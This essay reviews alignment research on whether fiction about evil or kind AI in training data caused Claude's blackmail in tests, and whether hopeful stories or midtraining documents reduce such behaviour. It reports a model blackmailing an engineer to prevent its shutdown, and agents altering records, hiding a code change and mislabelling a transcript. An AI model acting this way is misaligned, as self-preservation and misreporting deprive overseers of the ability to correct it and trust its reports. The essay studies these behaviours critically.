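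Anthropic's public comments went further than its evidence. Leistner, in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, quotes a company statement that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". Headlines narrowed "internet text" to fiction, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The journalists had some basis for this, because the technical post names science fiction as the most likely source. But that was a judgement, and the experiments don't trace the behaviour to any particular kind of text.

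### Does the remedy prove the cause?

Anthropic's two claims are not equally well supported. Reasonable evidence supports the claim that the blackmail came from pretraining. When the company ran a smaller version of its post-training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, as one would expect if post-training was failing to remove a tendency the model already had.

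The claim that stories of evil AI taught the model to blackmail rests largely on the success of good stories in reducing that behavior. This is weak evidence, since good stories could reduce blackmail even if evil AI stories didn't cause it. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories to the training data, but a direct test would remove the bad ones and check whether the model still resorted to blackmail. Tice and colleagues did remove text, but from the training data of a much smaller model that only answered multiple-choice questions.

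Other remedies worked without any stories. The most efficient was a small set of conversations in which a human user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Although these conversations feature no heroic AI, training on them cut misbehaviour on three related tests from 22% to about 3%. Training on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations very similar to the tests reduced the rate only to 15%, but adding the AI's ethical reasoning to the examples brought it down to about 3%. Anthropic concluded that a model learns more from reasons than from actions. In June, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reported broad improvements from a method that rewards good behaviour in realistic situations. If so many treatments help, the success of any one of them is weak evidence of what caused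 the misbehaviour.

The blackmail has at least two other plausible sources. Threats to expose an affair are common in crime novels and news reports about people, so a model could have learned the tactic there. It might also have worked it out from its instructions. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, an AI with the goal of serving American interests reasons that it can't do so once it is removed. This is the logic of Hawking's flooded anthill, and it would apply even to a goal-directed system that had never encountered stories about robot uprisings.

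The remedy also hasn't made the models safe in every setting. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but in a later study of simulated workplaces, Anthropic found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. A score of zero on one test doesn't mean that whatever caused the blackmail is gone.

### Larger models and later tests

In March 2026, OpenAI tried the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a much more capable model. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. OpenAI then trained all three extensively on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. It left out safety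 training so that this wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

On the original multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. That order mostly did not hold on other tests. On five of seven conversational tests, documents about good AI and documents about bad AI gave similar results, and neither version did worse than the one with no extra documents. On another, which tested concern for human welfare, the version trained on documents about bad AI behaved better. Good examples helped more on blackmail, as Anthropic also found. When the models carried out tasks as agents, the three versions were indistinguishable on average.

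OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI misconduct may make a model more familiar with the subject, so that later training can correct such behavior more easily. This would also explain why the model Tice and colleagues had trained on bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. If OpenAI is right, a story about a rebellious AI might sometimes leave a model slightly better behaved. OpenAI presents the idea only as a hypothesis, and says that other kinds of document, or more of them, might have a stronger effect.

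Research published in September shows how quickly later training can override what a model learns from documents. For *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice and the cheapest choice conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

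The researchers repeated this with a small change, making 164 of the practice examples favour the cheapest crew over the fair one. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found a similar weakness. Documents that linked helpful AI with compassion for animals made a model more compassionate than question-and-answer training did, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

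Anthropic's improvements did last through later training, possibly because that training also aimed to make the model harmless. The practice examples in the shipping experiment pushed the model in the opposite direction. So hopeful stories probably can't protect a model against later training that rewards something else. By the same reasoning, later training should override the effects of evil-AI stories fairly easily, at least in the situations it covers. Claude's blackmail happened in a situation that its later training had not covered.

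### Hopeful stories as training text

Some people have started producing stories about good AI without waiting for evidence that they affect how AI systems behave. In 2025 a small project called Hyperstition AI released five thousand AI-generated novels. Aaron Silverbook explains in *Silicon Morality Plays* that the novels retell well-known out-of-copyright plots, such as that of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, with a helpful AI companion who doesn't turn evil. He hoped that AI laboratories would use the books to find out quickly whether the hypothesis was wrong. A $5,000 grant paid part of the cost, according to Silverbook's *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*.

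Tice and colleagues tried 5,219 stories of this kind, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI friend, but they had much less effect than short documents written for particular dilemmas. The researchers point out that a novel is mostly plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply a story about a kind companion on a raft to a decision about sabotage. The short documents also resembled the test questions much more closely.

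The researchers had a little more success with 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special symbol. They used the symbol to avoid the word "AI" and everything that models already associate with it. When they told a model trained on these stories that it was this being, it made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. This is some evidence that a model can learn a role from fiction, though direct examples work better.

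Nobody yet knows what makes a story work for this purpose. Kutasov and colleagues think the good mental health of their characters was important, but admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. Literary quality may not affect how well a story works, but *Machining Friction*, an essay on the Hyperstition novels, criticizes them as "schematic, formulaic" and says they are probably dull to read.

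Stories written by AI may also carry messages nobody asked for. In *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, the Hacker News user networked quotes the essayist Gwern on the entries to a later Hyperstition contest. Gwern read many of them as disguised stories about chatbots, usually about how powerless AIs are and why they deserve more autonomy, and added that most judges hadn't noticed. Other readers might disagree, since almost any story about a servant or a prisoner can be read that way. But if Gwern is right, a developer who generated training stories in bulk could unintentionally add the theme of machine servitude to a collection meant to avoid it.

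### Self-preservation without revenge

Even if stories shape how models behave, these experiments provide almost no evidence about revenge. The multiple-choice questions cover deception, flattery, deliberate underperformance, resistance to change and the pursuit of power. Most of the bad answers would count as defence or domination in a story. Claude's blackmail was also defence, because it threatened the engineer to prevent a shutdown that hadn't happened yet.

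Tice and colleagues also gave their models a personality test, which comes closest to the subject of revenge. In one question, a user asks whether it's okay to destroy someone's business as payback for damage to their own, and two of the four possible replies encourage it. Models trained on text about well-behaved AI scored lower for psychopathy, the trait this question measures, than models trained on ordinary text. Removing text about AI made the scores for such traits worse, perhaps because the model had then learned little about how an AI should answer. Post-training removed most of these differences. The question is about helping a human take revenge, not about an AI avenging itself.

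To test for revenge, researchers would have to remove everything the AI could gain. Suppose the engineer has already replaced the AI, nothing can reverse the decision, and the AI can still send one last email. If it exposed the affair then, self-preservation couldn't be the reason. It might be acting on a grudge, or it might be playing the part of a wronged machine from a story, and the researchers would need another experiment to tell which.
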